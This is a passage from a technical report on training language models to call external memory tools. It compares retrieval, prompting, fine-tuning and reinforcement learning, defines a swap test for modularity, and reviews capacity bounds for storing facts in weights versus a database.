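# Fine-tuning language models to call memory tools: modularity and the cost of training

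## How a language model calls an external memory

A large language model is a program that takes a passage of text and produces the next token (a word or a piece of one), then the next, until its reply is complete. Its output depends on its weights and its context. The weights are billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. The context is the text the model is currently processing, including instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents the user has pasted in. The context has a maximum length, and text that doesn't fit has no effect on the reply.

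An external memory, or store, keeps information outside the model's weights and context. It may be a database, a document index or a folder of files. The model has no direct access to the store, so another program searches it or writes to it, and copies results into the context, where the model can use them like any other text. The model can start this process itself by emitting a memory call, which is text in a fixed format that the surrounding program recognizes and executes.

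One reason to give a language model an external memory is that its weights are fixed. In *Tool Use and Function Calling*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models, Lambert gives the example of a user who asks who the president is today. The weights reflect data only up to a cutoff date, and a single search supplies the missing information. Personal facts raise a different problem, since one set of weights usually serves many users, each with a separate history.

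The other reason to use an external memory is the limit on context. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, argue that longer contexts only postpone the problem. A conversation that runs for months will outgrow any window. It also changes topic, so a remark about food may be buried under hours of talk about programming, where models use it less reliably. Reading the whole history is also expensive. However, using a store instead can lower accuracy. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RAG in a Trenchcoat*, built a deliberately simple memory system that gives the model 5,000 to 7,000 tokens per question, 17 to 154 times fewer than the full history. On EverMemBench, a benchmark with histories of about a million tokens, it scored 7.1 points below the same model reading the whole history. More elaborate published systems trailed by 13 to 20 points.

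### Who starts the search

In the older and simpler arrangement, usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the surrounding program searches the memory before the model writes anything. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) describes a typical case, in which a program finds the five stored snippets closest in meaning to the user's current request and appends them to the prompt. The program measures closeness by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The answering model plays no part in the search and only receives the longer prompt.

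This search always runs, and the model needs no skill in calling tools. But it runs only once, on whatever the user typed. Putting the right memory in the context also doesn't guarantee that it affects the answer. Liu and colleagues mentioned rules in passing in old conversations, such as a requirement that every public endpoint of a web service limit how often a client can call it. They later asked for a new password-reset endpoint without mentioning the rule. Their system retrieved the rule in all 20 scenarios they checked, but the answering model did not reliably follow it. Presenting the same retrieved text more prominently closed most of the gap.

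In the second arrangement the model requests the search. The prompt in *From Passive Retrieval to Active Memory Navigation* (2026) instructs the model to judge first whether it has enough information, and if not, to query a memory bank through tools until it does. The model can word its own query, read the result and search again, but it can also fail to search when it should. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) gave a model tools named "remember" and "recall" and a window of only four messages, then had a user state five constraints on a trip early in the conversation. Without the tools the model recovered none of the five, as the design guaranteed, because the constraints had left the window. With the tools it could recover what it had saved, but the instructions called for a lookup only when the user asked for earlier information, which a simple request for an itinerary does not do.

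The two arrangements can be combined. In the system of Chhikara and colleagues, a model maintains the store through tool calls, choosing for each new fact whether to add it, update an existing entry, delete a contradicted one or do nothing. In *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling*, a program reads from that system automatically. Here, the writer is the model that decides what goes into memory, and the reader is the model that answers from it. One model may do both.

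### One fact, saved and looked up

Chhikara and colleagues illustrate the need for memory with a user who mentions being vegetarian and avoiding dairy, then asks for dinner ideas in a later session. An assistant without external memory might suggest chicken. Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, *Memory tool* (Claude Platform Docs), specifies a call format in which the memory is a folder of files that the developer controls. The example below shows this case in that format, with an invented file name.

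Before the first session, the harness (the program around the model that supplies prompts and tools, runs the calls and returns the results) places a description of the memory tool in the context. The user mentions the diet. The model emits a call:

`{"command": "create", "path": "/memories/diet.txt", "file_text": "Vegetarian. Avoids dairy."}`

Generation pauses while the harness creates the file and adds a line to the context: `File created successfully at: /memories/diet.txt`. The model then resumes and replies to the user. When the session ends, its context disappears, but the file stays on disk.

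Weeks later the user opens a new session and asks what to cook tonight. Nothing in the context mentions a diet. The model emits `{"command": "view", "path": "/memories"}`, and the harness returns a list of the files in the folder with their sizes. The model then calls `view` on `/memories/diet.txt`, and the harness returns the contents with line numbers. The restriction enters the context only at this point, and the model then suggests a dish such as a chickpea curry made with coconut milk.

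The model's weights don't change during this process. The good answer depended on the model writing a useful note without being asked, looking in the folder when the question gave no hint that it should, and applying what it found. These habits make up a memory policy, which covers when to search, store, revise or delete, and what to put in the call. In Anthropic's setup, part of the policy is in the prompt, because the service automatically adds an instruction to view the memory directory before doing anything else. Developers can add their own guidance to the prompt, such as to record only what is relevant to a given topic, and can reword it at any time. Training puts the policy in the weights, where it can't be edited by rewording text.

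### Three ways to get the calls

A developer can have a language model call an external memory without further training by writing instructions in the prompt. These instructions form the interface. They list each tool's name, purpose and arguments, and specify how the model should mark a call. In *Learning to Remember* (2026), the prompt describes tools for adding, deleting and listing memories. An added entry needs a title and some content, and the model must wrap each call in a fixed pair of markers. *Agentic Memory* (2026) has a stricter layout, with reasoning, calls and the final answer each inside their own markers so that a program can parse the output. Both systems also train the model but keep the instructions in the prompt, so the model learns to use the tools with one particular version of the interface.

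Models don't always follow the instructions for calling a tool. In *Mem-α*, Wang, Takanobu and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, a memory tool whose type argument accepted only three values, including "semantic". The model kept writing "semantic_memory", which the program rejected. The smaller Qwen3-4B used the correct value. A valid call can still be useless if the model saves the wrong information or searches with a poor query, and a parser can't detect either mistake.

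In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect transcripts in which the tools are used well, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make the calls in those transcripts more probable. The optimizer usually skips the tool results, because the model should learn to write queries, not to imitate the search engine's output. According to Lambert, this training teaches basic formatting and the choice of tool, and is often enough to establish the skill. The transcripts are hard to get because paying people to write them is expensive. Most current collections therefore come from other models, and a model that imitates them also picks up those models' habits.

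Reinforcement learning does not require example transcripts. The model attempts a task several times, and each complete attempt, including its calls and the results they return, is a rollout. A program scores each rollout. In the simplest scheme it uses an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result and is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if not. The optimizer then makes the text of high-scoring rollouts more probable and that of low-scoring ones less so. This method needs a reference answer, but nobody has to specify how to search well. However, a single score for the whole rollout gives little information about which searches helped.

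Either kind of training can update all of the model's weights or only a small addition to them. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains a low-rank adapter, two much smaller matrices B and A, so that the model computes with W₀ + BA. An operator can store the adapter separately (35 megabytes, against 350 gigabytes for the full GPT-3, in one configuration), swap it for another, or merge it permanently into the weights.

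### Early history, 2021 to 2025

The first of these systems needed training because their models had never used tools. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only web browser that it operated with commands such as searching, following a link and quoting a passage. GPT-3 had been trained only on ordinary text, so the researchers taught it the command format with about 6,000 demonstrations recorded by people. They then trained a scoring model on roughly 16,000 human comparisons between pairs of answers. Their best system generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. Reinforcement learning against the same scores helped less. Judges preferred the resulting model to one trained only on the demonstrations 58% of the time, against 68% for picking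 the best of 64.

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, removed most of the human labor. They prompted GPT-J, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, to insert candidate calls to a search engine, a calculator and other tools into ordinary web text. A program executed each call and kept it only if including the call and its result reduced the error in predicting the following words by at least a set threshold. The baseline was the error with no call or with the call but no result, whichever was lower. After fine-tuning on the remaining calls, accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rose from 12.8% to 17.7%. GPT-3, about 26 times larger, reached 22.6% without tools. The method generated every training call independently, so the training data had no examples of one call building on another. The fine-tuned model could not reword a failed search, and Schick and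 colleagues reported that small changes in the wording of the input often altered whether it called a tool.

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) obtained memory calls with no training of its own. It used GPT-4's existing ability to call functions described in its prompt to move text between the context and outside storage. When the context was nearly full, the harness inserted a warning so that the model could save what mattered before old messages dropped out. On questions about earlier conversations, GPT-4 scored 32.1% when it had only a summary of them and 92.5% when it could search the full record. The older GPT-3.5 reached 66.9% with the same tools. GPT-3.5 did markedly worse on document questions, which Packer and colleagues attributed to its limited function calling. Even the stronger models often stopped paging through search results too early. A "prompt only" method therefore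 still relies on general training in tool use that someone else has done, though the developer adds no training specific to memory.

Research turned to reinforcement learning in 2025. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters to search Wikipedia, rewarding them when the final answer exactly matched the reference wording. Scores were averaged over seven question sets, five of them not used in training. The 7-billion-parameter model did worse when a prompt told it how to search (0.206) than when a program searched once on its behalf (0.304). After reinforcement learning with search, it scored 0.431.

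Search does not account for all of that gain. A model trained the same way without a search engine scored 0.276, while the untrained model scored 0.181 when answering directly, so some of the improvement probably comes from better reasoning or from learning to answer in the form that exact match accepts. The advantage was also smaller in the 3-billion-parameter model, where the better of the trained versions scored 0.325 and a single automatic search scored 0.270.

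Wang and colleagues found a similar improvement for writing. They trained only the writer, Qwen3-4B, and left the search method and a larger answering model unchanged. The average score using the writer's memories was 0.389 with instructions alone and 0.642 after reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1 mini, a stronger commercial model using the same prompts and memory layout, scored 0.517. This comparison is cleaner than the one for search because the answering model stayed fixed and could not have learned the test's preferred phrasing. However, the test data were of the same kinds as the training data.

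Both gains are large, but each came from training with one particular setup. Jin and colleagues used one copy of Wikipedia, one search method and one way of marking a query, while Wang and colleagues used one three-part memory and one set of tools for editing it. When a setup changes, rewriting a prompt is easier than retraining the weights. What does training add to a model that already follows instructions about its memory, and which parts of the setup does it make harder to change?

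## What modularity means and how to test for it

In this report, a part of a memory system is modular if a developer can replace it without retraining the other parts. The developer may still rewrite a prompt, rebuild an index or write some connecting code. This definition adapts an idea from *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972), which lists the ability to replace one module without reassembling the whole system among the advances of modular programming. In a system built around a language model, the expensive counterpart of reassembly is training. *Modularity in Deep Learning*, a 2023 survey, found no universally accepted definition of modularity beyond the idea that a modular thing breaks down into smaller units. That idea is too weak to be useful here, because any system can be described as a set of smaller units.

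Parnas also showed why dividing a system into parts isn't enough. He compared two designs for a small indexing program. In one, each processing step had its own module and every module read the stored text directly, so changing how the program packed characters into memory meant changing every module. The other hid the storage behind a few functions, so the same change affected only the module that contained them. A language model's weights can hold a similar hidden assumption, such as that a search call always has a certain form, but a developer can't find and edit that assumption as they could a line of code.

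### The five parts

*AutoMem* (2026) divides a memory architecture into encoding, storing, retrieving and managing, which are the steps information passes through. For replacing parts of the system, it is more useful to divide it by what developers change.

The stored contents are the facts, notes or documents themselves. The search engine and storage format, which determine how the store arranges and finds those contents, count as one part because each restricts the other. For example, *AutoMem* points out that a search that follows links between entries needs a store arranged as a graph. The other three parts are the interface, the answering model and the memory policy. One model often supplies both the answers and the policy, in which case a developer can't replace either alone unless the policy sits in a prompt or a removable adapter.

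### The swap test

A swap test replaces one part of a system and measures performance again without retraining anything, because retraining can repair a bad fit before anyone measures it. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024), which cuts image classifiers into reusable pieces, similarly argues that retraining a model assembled from such pieces may raise its accuracy but hides how good the pieces were.

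A fall in the score doesn't by itself prove a bad fit, since the new part may simply be worse. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, deal with this for a change of answering model. They score the new model on a store that another model wrote, then on a store that it wrote itself, and compute

retained performance = (score on inherited store − chance) / (score on own store − chance)

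A value of 1 means that using the inherited store doesn't lower performance. The same measure works for a trained caller, but the baseline is the untrained model with a suitable prompt, which is stricter than chance. Suppose a model trained on one set of tools scores 0.55 on a new set, where the prompted untrained model scores 0.40 and a model retrained on the new tools scores 0.70. The old training gives a gain of 0.15 over the baseline and retraining gives 0.30, so the old training has kept half its value. A value near 1 means the policy is modular with respect to its tools, while a value near 0 means that prompting the untrained model would have worked about as well on the new tools.

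The test for the stored contents is to change the facts and ask about the new ones. The system passes if it answers as accurately from the new contents as it did from the old. The model must not be able to answer the questions from its weights, which is hard to arrange. In *MemGym*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that frontier models scored 0.70 to 0.85 on their research questions with no memory at all. After the researchers replaced the names, people and numbers with invented ones, scores without memory fell to nearly zero.

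When the search engine is replaced, the score should rise or fall with the quality of the new engine's results. A lack of error messages is weak evidence that the replacement worked. Goyal and Ray upgraded an embedding model and gained 11.9 points of accuracy when they rebuilt the whole index, but only 5.0 when they rebuilt half. The half-rebuilt index raised no error because both versions of the model produce lists of 1,024 numbers.

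Changing the interface is the cleanest test of modularity, because a developer can rename the tools or reorder their arguments without changing what the tools do. Any change in the score then comes from the fit between the model and the interface, and a modular system's score stays the same. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, ran a small version of this test on Qwen3.5-4B before any memory training. Giving its file tool an unfamiliar name shifted the average log-probability of each token in a call by at most 0.013, or about 1%. This measures how readily the model produces the call, not whether it completes the task.

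The retained-performance ratio applies directly to the answering model. To test the memory policy, the tester replaces whatever makes the memory decisions and keeps the store and the answering model. The new policy passes if it can find, use and update what the old one stored. Xu and colleagues also hold the reasoning model fixed when they compare memory strategies, but they warn that memory alters the model's later actions, so the difference in scores does not measure memory alone.

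*HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) exchanges whole memory systems behind a common interface while holding the agent fixed, which amounts to a swap test of the store and its search engine together. However, it treats the portability of memory as a design property to be documented on a card that accompanies the system, rather than measured. A card can record that an export function exists, but a test is needed to show how well another model performs with the exported file.

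### What modularity is not

A model can generalise to new questions without being modular. Jin and colleagues tested their search-trained models on unfamiliar question sets but kept the search setup the same. Success on this test shows that the habit of searching carries over to new questions, but not how a new search engine would affect it.

Luo and colleagues trained one policy on shopping, software repair, research and machine-learning tasks together. The tasks share weights, so no one can remove what the policy learned about shopping and leave the rest intact. Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues (2023), in *Modular Deep Learning*, call fully shared weights non-modular for this reason, and reserve "modular" for units that trainers can update without changing the others. Their survey is about modules inside a network, though, and a memory system with fully shared weights can still have a replaceable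 store.

Tidy code is easy to mistake for modularity. *MemFactory* (2026) offers researchers "Lego-like" software modules for building and training memory agents. These save programming time, but weights trained with one set of modules may still fail with another. Parnas made a similar complaint in 1972, that the systems people most often cited as problem cases were highly modularized programs.

### Five arrangements compared

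Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, inserted database lookups into a model's pretraining text and excluded the returned facts from the training objective. The model learns to write a query naming an entity and a relation, such as a person and a birth date, and an operator can correct a fact by editing the database. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, dropped the written query. Their model emits a special token, and the program uses the model's internal state at that point as the search vector. Anyone can still edit the text of a fact, but a different model can't use the index because its keys are internal states of the original model.

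The other arrangement puts a small trained controller beside a frozen model. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a table of learned scores to determine, at each step, how much to retrieve, whether to reuse an old plan and when to prune the store. The table is updated after each task based on whether the task succeeded. In *Factored Agents* (Roth, Hidey and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o plans in ordinary language and a small fine-tuned model writes the formatted call.

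The table marks what each arrangement leaves replaceable in principle, meaning that nothing in the design forces retraining.

| Arrangement | Stored contents | Search engine or storage format | Interface | Answering model | Memory policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval by the program | Yes | Yes | None: the model sees no tools | Yes | Yes, by editing the program |
| Prompted frozen model | Yes | Yes | Yes, by editing the prompt | Yes | Yes, by editing the prompt |
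| Fine-tuned caller that also answers | Yes | Partly: results should resemble those in training | No | No | Only by removing an adapter or retraining |
| Model pre-trained to look facts up | Yes | Partly with written queries; no with internal-state queries | No | No | No |
| Trained controller beside a frozen model | Yes | Yes, with connecting code | Partly: the controller knows a fixed set of operations | Yes | Yes |

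A "yes" means only that the swap is possible, and a later section covers how trained callers perform after one. Jiang and colleagues call their controller "backend-agnostic" but explain that the phrase describes the interface and doesn't mean equal gains on every store. If a store doesn't support a setting, the connecting code drops it, so several of the controller's options may become identical and the controller wastes trials trying to tell them apart. They also chose three of its settings separately for each language model, using 30 practice tasks, so even replacing the answering model takes some tuning. Roth and colleagues' planner stays replaceable, but their approach took more work because they trained a new call-writing model for each benchmark, with 11,241 synthetic examples for the 30 tools in one of them.

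### The case for the prompted model

The prompted model is the only tool-using arrangement in the table with "yes" in every column. In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026), a system prompt tells the model to keep lessons from past feedback in files, to read and edit them through tools, and to give the files general names so that later tasks can reuse them. The developer can change this policy by editing the prompt. When a better model comes out, the developer gives it the same prompt and files, without collecting training data or risking damage to other abilities through training.

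It can also be the more accurate choice. In *mem-agent*, Tekparmak and Kaya (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to keep linked notes in a folder, and it scored 75% on a benchmark they built for that format. The only model that beat it was a general-purpose Qwen model nearly 60 times larger that had not received their training.

The argument is weaker for small models. The untrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 39% on the same benchmark, according to the *mem agent* model card. Luo and colleagues found that an untrained Qwen3.5-4B succeeded, on average, in 17.4% of long tasks that overflow its context. Adding the memory system of Chhikara and colleagues raised this to 19.7%, and adding a descendant of MemGPT raised it to 17.8%. Reinforcement learning with ordinary files as memory raised it to 54.4%. Much of that gain probably comes from learning the tasks rather than from better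 use of memory. Success on the shopping tasks alone rose from 11.6% to 97.1%, and a model trained to summarise its own context, without files, averaged 48.0%.

Size alone doesn't remove the problem either. Kimi K2, a far larger open model, scored 36% on the *mem-agent* benchmark. In *Memory in the Loop*, agents built on GPT-5-class models saved the same travel constraint up to four times in different words, then searched the store once and received eight entries. Those entries typically covered only four of the five constraints, so the reply missed one that was in the store. GPT-5.5 recovered all five in two runs out of five. At that small scale, telling the model to restate the constraints in every reply worked better than giving it memory tools.

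The choice of interface can narrow the gap without training. Luo and colleagues found that the untrained model assigned higher probability to ordinary file operations than to six purpose-built memory tools, whether the task was to store, retrieve, revise or remove information. When they trained a copy of the model with the purpose-built tools, it tried them in only 53 of 261,941 responses. A developer who relies on prompting therefore has a reason to present memory as a folder of files, since file operations appear often in the code models are trained on.

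### File-based memory tools from model providers

Anthropic's memory tool for developers takes this form. The developer's application runs the calls, so the store is on the developer's side. According to Claude Platform Docs, the folder name in the call, `/memories`, is just a prefix, which the application can map to a separate directory for each user, to keys in a database or to encrypted files. The developer can therefore fully replace both the contents and the storage format.

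The interface to Claude's memory tool is largely fixed. The tool must be called "memory", the developer can't define its arguments, and the application has to handle six commands, which are view, create, replace text, insert, delete and rename. The format of the returned text is more flexible, because Claude reads whatever the application sends back. All models from Claude 4 onward support the tool, so a developer can switch among them and keep both the store and the code. Switching to another company's model would leave the files intact but require new tools to access them.

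Developers who control the store must also make sure the application rejects any path that leads outside the memory folder. The documentation advises them to cap file sizes, remove files that nobody has opened for a long time and strip out sensitive data if they need a firm guarantee. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that users of its consumer apps can read, edit or delete each of the short memory files listed in the settings. Users can therefore replace the contents of memory, while developers using the tool can also choose where the memory is stored.

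### Hard cases

A fine-tuned caller might accept any database but only one call format. Tekparmak and Kaya's model comes close to this. It writes Python calls to a fixed set of functions, and it requires one file about the user plus a folder of files about people and organisations, linked by their full paths. Those files can hold facts about anyone, so the contents are modular, but the interface is fixed. A programmer can often work around this with code that translates the old calls into whatever a new database requires. Translation isn't enough when the new database can do something the old calls can't express. If a database can filter by date but the model wasn't trained to include dates in its calls, the feature goes unused until someone retrains the model. Tekparmak and Kaya also offer their model as a memory server that a larger model can query. The larger model can then be replaced,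 but the small one still depends on its file layout.

It is less clear whether a memory file is modular if a different model can read it but not maintain it. *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (2026) uses the term "model transferability" for whether agents with different core models can reuse a memory, but reading a memory and keeping it up to date are separate skills. Goyal and Ray had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B summarise 48 synthetic histories as notes, then exchange them. Qwen answered 47.2% of questions correctly from its own notes and 33.9% from Llama's, a retained performance of about 0.72. Llama answered 37.6% correctly from its own notes and 47.5% from Qwen's, a retained performance of about 1.26.

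Llama's worse notes explain the low ratio in one direction better than the idea that notes are tied to the model that wrote them. In a preliminary check, Llama's notes kept 64.5% of the evidence the questions needed, against 85.6% for Qwen's, and a partial attempt to rewrite notes in the new reader's style recovered nothing. Because a weak writer can lower the ratio in one direction, notes have to be exchanged both ways. When the two models filled in records with a fixed structure, accuracy changed by about a tenth of a point or less. But Goyal and Ray designed that structure around the fields in their test data, so real conversations might fit it less well.

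Repairing the inherited notes was much harder than reading them. Rewriting them never restored 90% of the performance that the new model reached with its own notes. With the original history to work from, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 cases, but Llama never did because it hit its output limit before finishing. A file like this is modular with respect to the model that reads it but not the policy that maintains it, so a swap test should give the new model facts to add and correct as well as questions to answer.

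The last case is an adapter that can be removed cleanly but works with only one base model. Pfeiffer and colleagues count such add-ons as modules, since developers can attach or remove them. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, so developers can replace the memory policy. They can't replace the base model and keep the same adapter, because the adapter consists of corrections to that model's weights. It won't fit a new model whose matrices are a different size. If the sizes match, it will load without an error but apply corrections that were computed for other weights. The adapter also stops being removable if the operator merges it into the base model's weights and discards the originals.

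## Facts in the weights compared with facts in a store

A developer could skip the store and fine-tune the model on questions and answers about a set of facts until it answers correctly. This is the least modular choice, because the facts and the answering model become one part, and correcting a single address requires more training. Its practical advantages are that the model answers without waiting for a call and no search can return the wrong record.

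Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, compared this approach with training a model to look the same facts up in a database. Their argument for lookup has four premises:

1. A model's parameter count limits how many unrelated facts it can memorize.
2. A model of fixed size can write the correct query for any number of facts.
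3. Training produces such a model in practice, and not one that has merely memorized its training examples.
4. For a model that already has other abilities, learning the lookup takes less training than memorizing and does less damage to those abilities.

They prove the two claims about size and support the two about training with experiments.

### How many parameters the facts need

In their setup a fact has a name, an attribute and a value, such as Kenny McRoy, birth date, 19 May 1998. Each invented person has four attributes. A program picks the values at random, so knowing one fact doesn't help you guess another.

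The proof works by counting. Suppose there are N people, and the four attributes have V₁, V₂, V₃ and V₄ possible values. The number of different databases that could exist is (V₁ × V₂ × V₃ × V₄)^N. A model that answers from its weights gives one fixed answer to each question, so any one setting of the weights can be fully correct for only one of those databases. If the model has P parameters and each holds b bits, there are at most 2^(bP) settings. A model that could learn any of the databases needs at least as many settings as there are databases:

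2^(bP) ≥ (V₁ × V₂ × V₃ × V₄)^N

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the lower bound:

P ≥ (N / b) × (log₂ V₁ + log₂ V₂ + log₂ V₃ + log₂ V₄)

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits per person |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | 7 | 2.8 |
| Birth date | 16,800 | 14.0 |
| Current address | 213 | 7.7 |
| Occupation | 100 | 6.6 |
| Total | | 31.2 |

At 2 bits per parameter, a million people therefore need about 16 million parameters.

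The minimum depends heavily on b. The bound is proven only if b is the number of bits used to store each parameter. With 16-bit parameters, the minimum for a million people falls to about 2 million parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li measured the figure of 2 bits per parameter by training several kinds of model on similar synthetic biographies. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated 3.6 bits per parameter for models in the GPT family, which would put the minimum at about 9 million.

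Houliston and colleagues also measured the requirement directly by training models of many sizes and recording the smallest that recalled at least 95% of the facts. That size grew linearly, by about 8 parameters per fact. At 7.8 bits per fact (31.2 divided by four), that is about 1 bit per parameter, half of what Allen-Zhu and Li found. Training length may explain part of the difference. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) reports that Allen-Zhu and Li reached 2 bits per parameter when the model saw each fact 1,000 times and only 1 bit when it saw each fact 100 times. Houliston and colleagues trained for up to 100,000 steps of 128 examples, or up to about 400 views per fact for a set of 32,000.

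Basareh and colleagues dispute the linear relationship. They searched much harder for good training settings, showed the model each fact up to 40,000 times, and found that the width a model needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts, over a range from 45 to 49,920 facts. The part of the model outside its embedding table then grows only with the square of that logarithm. But the embedding table has a row for every entity, and in their setup it grows along with the facts. The total parameter count still has to satisfy the counting bound. They also cite a proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that roughly √N parameters are enough to memorize N facts. By the same counting, each of those parameters would have to hold about √N bits, which is more than an ordinary 16-bit parameter can hold once N passes a few hundred.

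The capacity limit is real, but it is a weak argument for giving a personal assistant an external memory. Sixteen million parameters is 0.2% of an 8-billion-parameter model, and ten thousand facts about one user would need about 40,000 parameters. Capacity matters for small models and very large collections. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorizing all of Wikidata, a public database of general facts, would take about 1,000 billion parameters, although Basareh and colleagues think the training behind that estimate was too short. For a single user's memory, the argument has to rest mostly on the other premises.

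### A lookup model that does not grow

Houliston and colleagues then prove that a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, can write the right query for any number of people with at most 8 blocks. A block lets each token gather information from earlier tokens and processes the result. For the question "Where was Thierry de Sienne born?", the model has to produce `FIND birthplace FOR Thierry de Sienne`. It must recognise the attribute from the fixed words around the name, then copy the name.

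They construct the model by hand:

- Blocks 1 to 3 record each token's position and compare the start of the question with the known opening for each attribute. When one matches ("Where was" for birthplace), the model marks the last word of the opening.
- Block 4 finds the question mark, works out from the two positions how many tokens the name has, and supplies the fixed part of the query.
- Blocks 5 to 7 calculate, for each new token of the query, how far back the matching token of the name lies, and copy it.
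- Block 8 closes the call after the last token of the name.

None of these steps stores a name, so the model's size doesn't depend on how many people the database holds. It does depend on the number of attributes. The model's width grows in proportion to that number, and its total parameter count grows with the square. Recall is therefore "unbounded" in the number of people but not in the kinds of question. This limit could matter for a database with thousands of relations. *KARLA* (2026), which cites this theory as motivation, argues that methods relying on annotated demonstrations of tool use don't scale to the number of relations in a typical knowledge base, and generates its training examples from the knowledge base itself.

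This result shows that suitable weights exist, but not whether training would find them. The proof also assumes that every question ends with a question mark and contains no others, that the tokenizer splits the text exactly where the name begins and ends, and that no attribute's opening words appear inside another's. A request like "remind me where Thierry's from" doesn't meet these assumptions. The 31 bits per person are still stored, but on a disk, which is cheaper than weights and easier to edit, and the database must return exactly the right record when the model queries it.

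### From memorizing to querying

To see whether training finds such a solution, Houliston and colleagues trained very small models from scratch, with two layers and 2,000 to 600,000 parameters. One group learned to answer the questions directly, while the other learned to write a database query, read the returned value and put it into a sentence.

For the models that answered directly, the size needed for 95% recall kept rising with the number of facts. Higher recall also required larger models, and the increase in size was greater for larger sets of facts. For the models with a database, the required size also rose at first but stopped growing at about 1,000 facts.

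The trained models' results on databases they had never seen show why. Below about 1,000 training facts, models with a tool memorized their examples much as models without one did, and performed poorly on new databases. Above that number, their accuracy on new databases rose sharply. Houliston and colleagues compare this to "grokking", in which a network that has memorized its training data later switches to a general rule.

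This test swaps the stored contents, and the result depends on how varied the training data is. A model trained on too few facts can emit well-formed calls without having learned to look things up. A developer who trains a caller on one user's few hundred notes might run into this problem, though the threshold of 1,000 comes from these tiny models and this narrow task, and there is no reason to expect the same number elsewhere. The test changed only the facts and kept the same questions, four attributes and query format, so it doesn't show what would happen if the interface were swapped.

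### Teaching facts to a model that already works

Most developers start from a pretrained model, which can lose existing abilities during fine-tuning. Houliston and colleagues fine-tuned six pretrained models: SmolLM2 models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion. They trained each model either to memorize between 500 and 50,000 facts or to query a database for them, until it recalled at least 95%.

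General ability was measured with HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most plausible of four endings to a passage. Models that learned to look facts up kept almost all of their accuracy at every dataset size, and with 500 facts each kept at least 98% of its original score. Models that memorized the facts lost accuracy, and the loss was larger for small models and for more facts. Even the larger models declined beyond 10,000 facts.

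They also measured how much training had changed the models' predictions on ordinary text, by comparing the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models gave to each next token on 100 everyday prompts. Predictions changed very little in models that learned to look facts up (less than 0.04 with 500 facts, where 0 means no change), and the change didn't grow with the size of the database. Memorizing the facts changed predictions more, and the change was far larger for small models with close to 50,000 facts.

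Learning to call the tool took fewer than 20 training steps, as long as the dataset was big enough for the model to use the tool at all. Memorizing took more steps as the number of facts grew, reaching thousands for the largest set. The Llama models learned the lookup more easily than the SmolLM2 models, probably because their earlier training had prepared them for it.

Houliston and colleagues attribute the damage from memorizing to limited capacity, with new facts overwriting old knowledge, and to interference between updates. Their own lower bound suggests that interference is the larger cause. Fifty thousand of these facts contain about 390,000 bits, which would fill about 200,000 parameters at 2 bits each, or around 0.14% of the smallest model. Storing the facts efficiently would therefore displace very little. More likely, each update changes weights that many other abilities share.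 Most of the damage occurred early in training, while the model was learning the bulk of the facts, so stopping a little short of full recall would not have avoided it.

The experiment can't fully separate the effect of what the models learned from the effect of how long they trained, because the lookup models received far fewer updates. This hardly matters for a developer choosing between the two methods, since both groups reached the same recall. It matters more for predicting what happens when the lookup is hard to learn. Learning to copy a name into a fixed query takes 20 steps, but learning when to search a messy store and how to reword a failed query may take thousands, and the disturbance could then be larger. HellaSwag is also a narrow test that would not detect a change in, for example, how often the model refuses harmful requests.

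Houliston and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Training the tool use was sometimes slightly unstable, and they had to stop once the model had learned the call to keep it from losing capabilities. The facts were synthetic and the database returned exact answers to exact queries, whereas a memory of old conversations has to match a vague question to loosely worded notes. Looking up a fact also takes longer each time, because the model has to write the query and wait. Odonnat (2026), in a talk also called *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, listed other kinds of question, other tools and more complex agents as future extensions.

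### Keeping facts out of the weights from the start

The fine-tuned models above had already absorbed a lot of knowledge before they learned to use the database. A different approach is to keep a model from memorizing facts in the first place. Earlier systems built retrieval into pretraining, but they still stored facts in their weights as well. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) traces this work through REALM, RETRO and Atlas, and describes how RETRO used a very large external datastore to match larger models that had none.

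Limited Memory Language Models are an attempt to prevent this. In Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, the conference version of the work on database lookups described earlier, the training text for "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769" has a lookup for Napoleon's birth date, and the value it returns, just before the date. The training objective is

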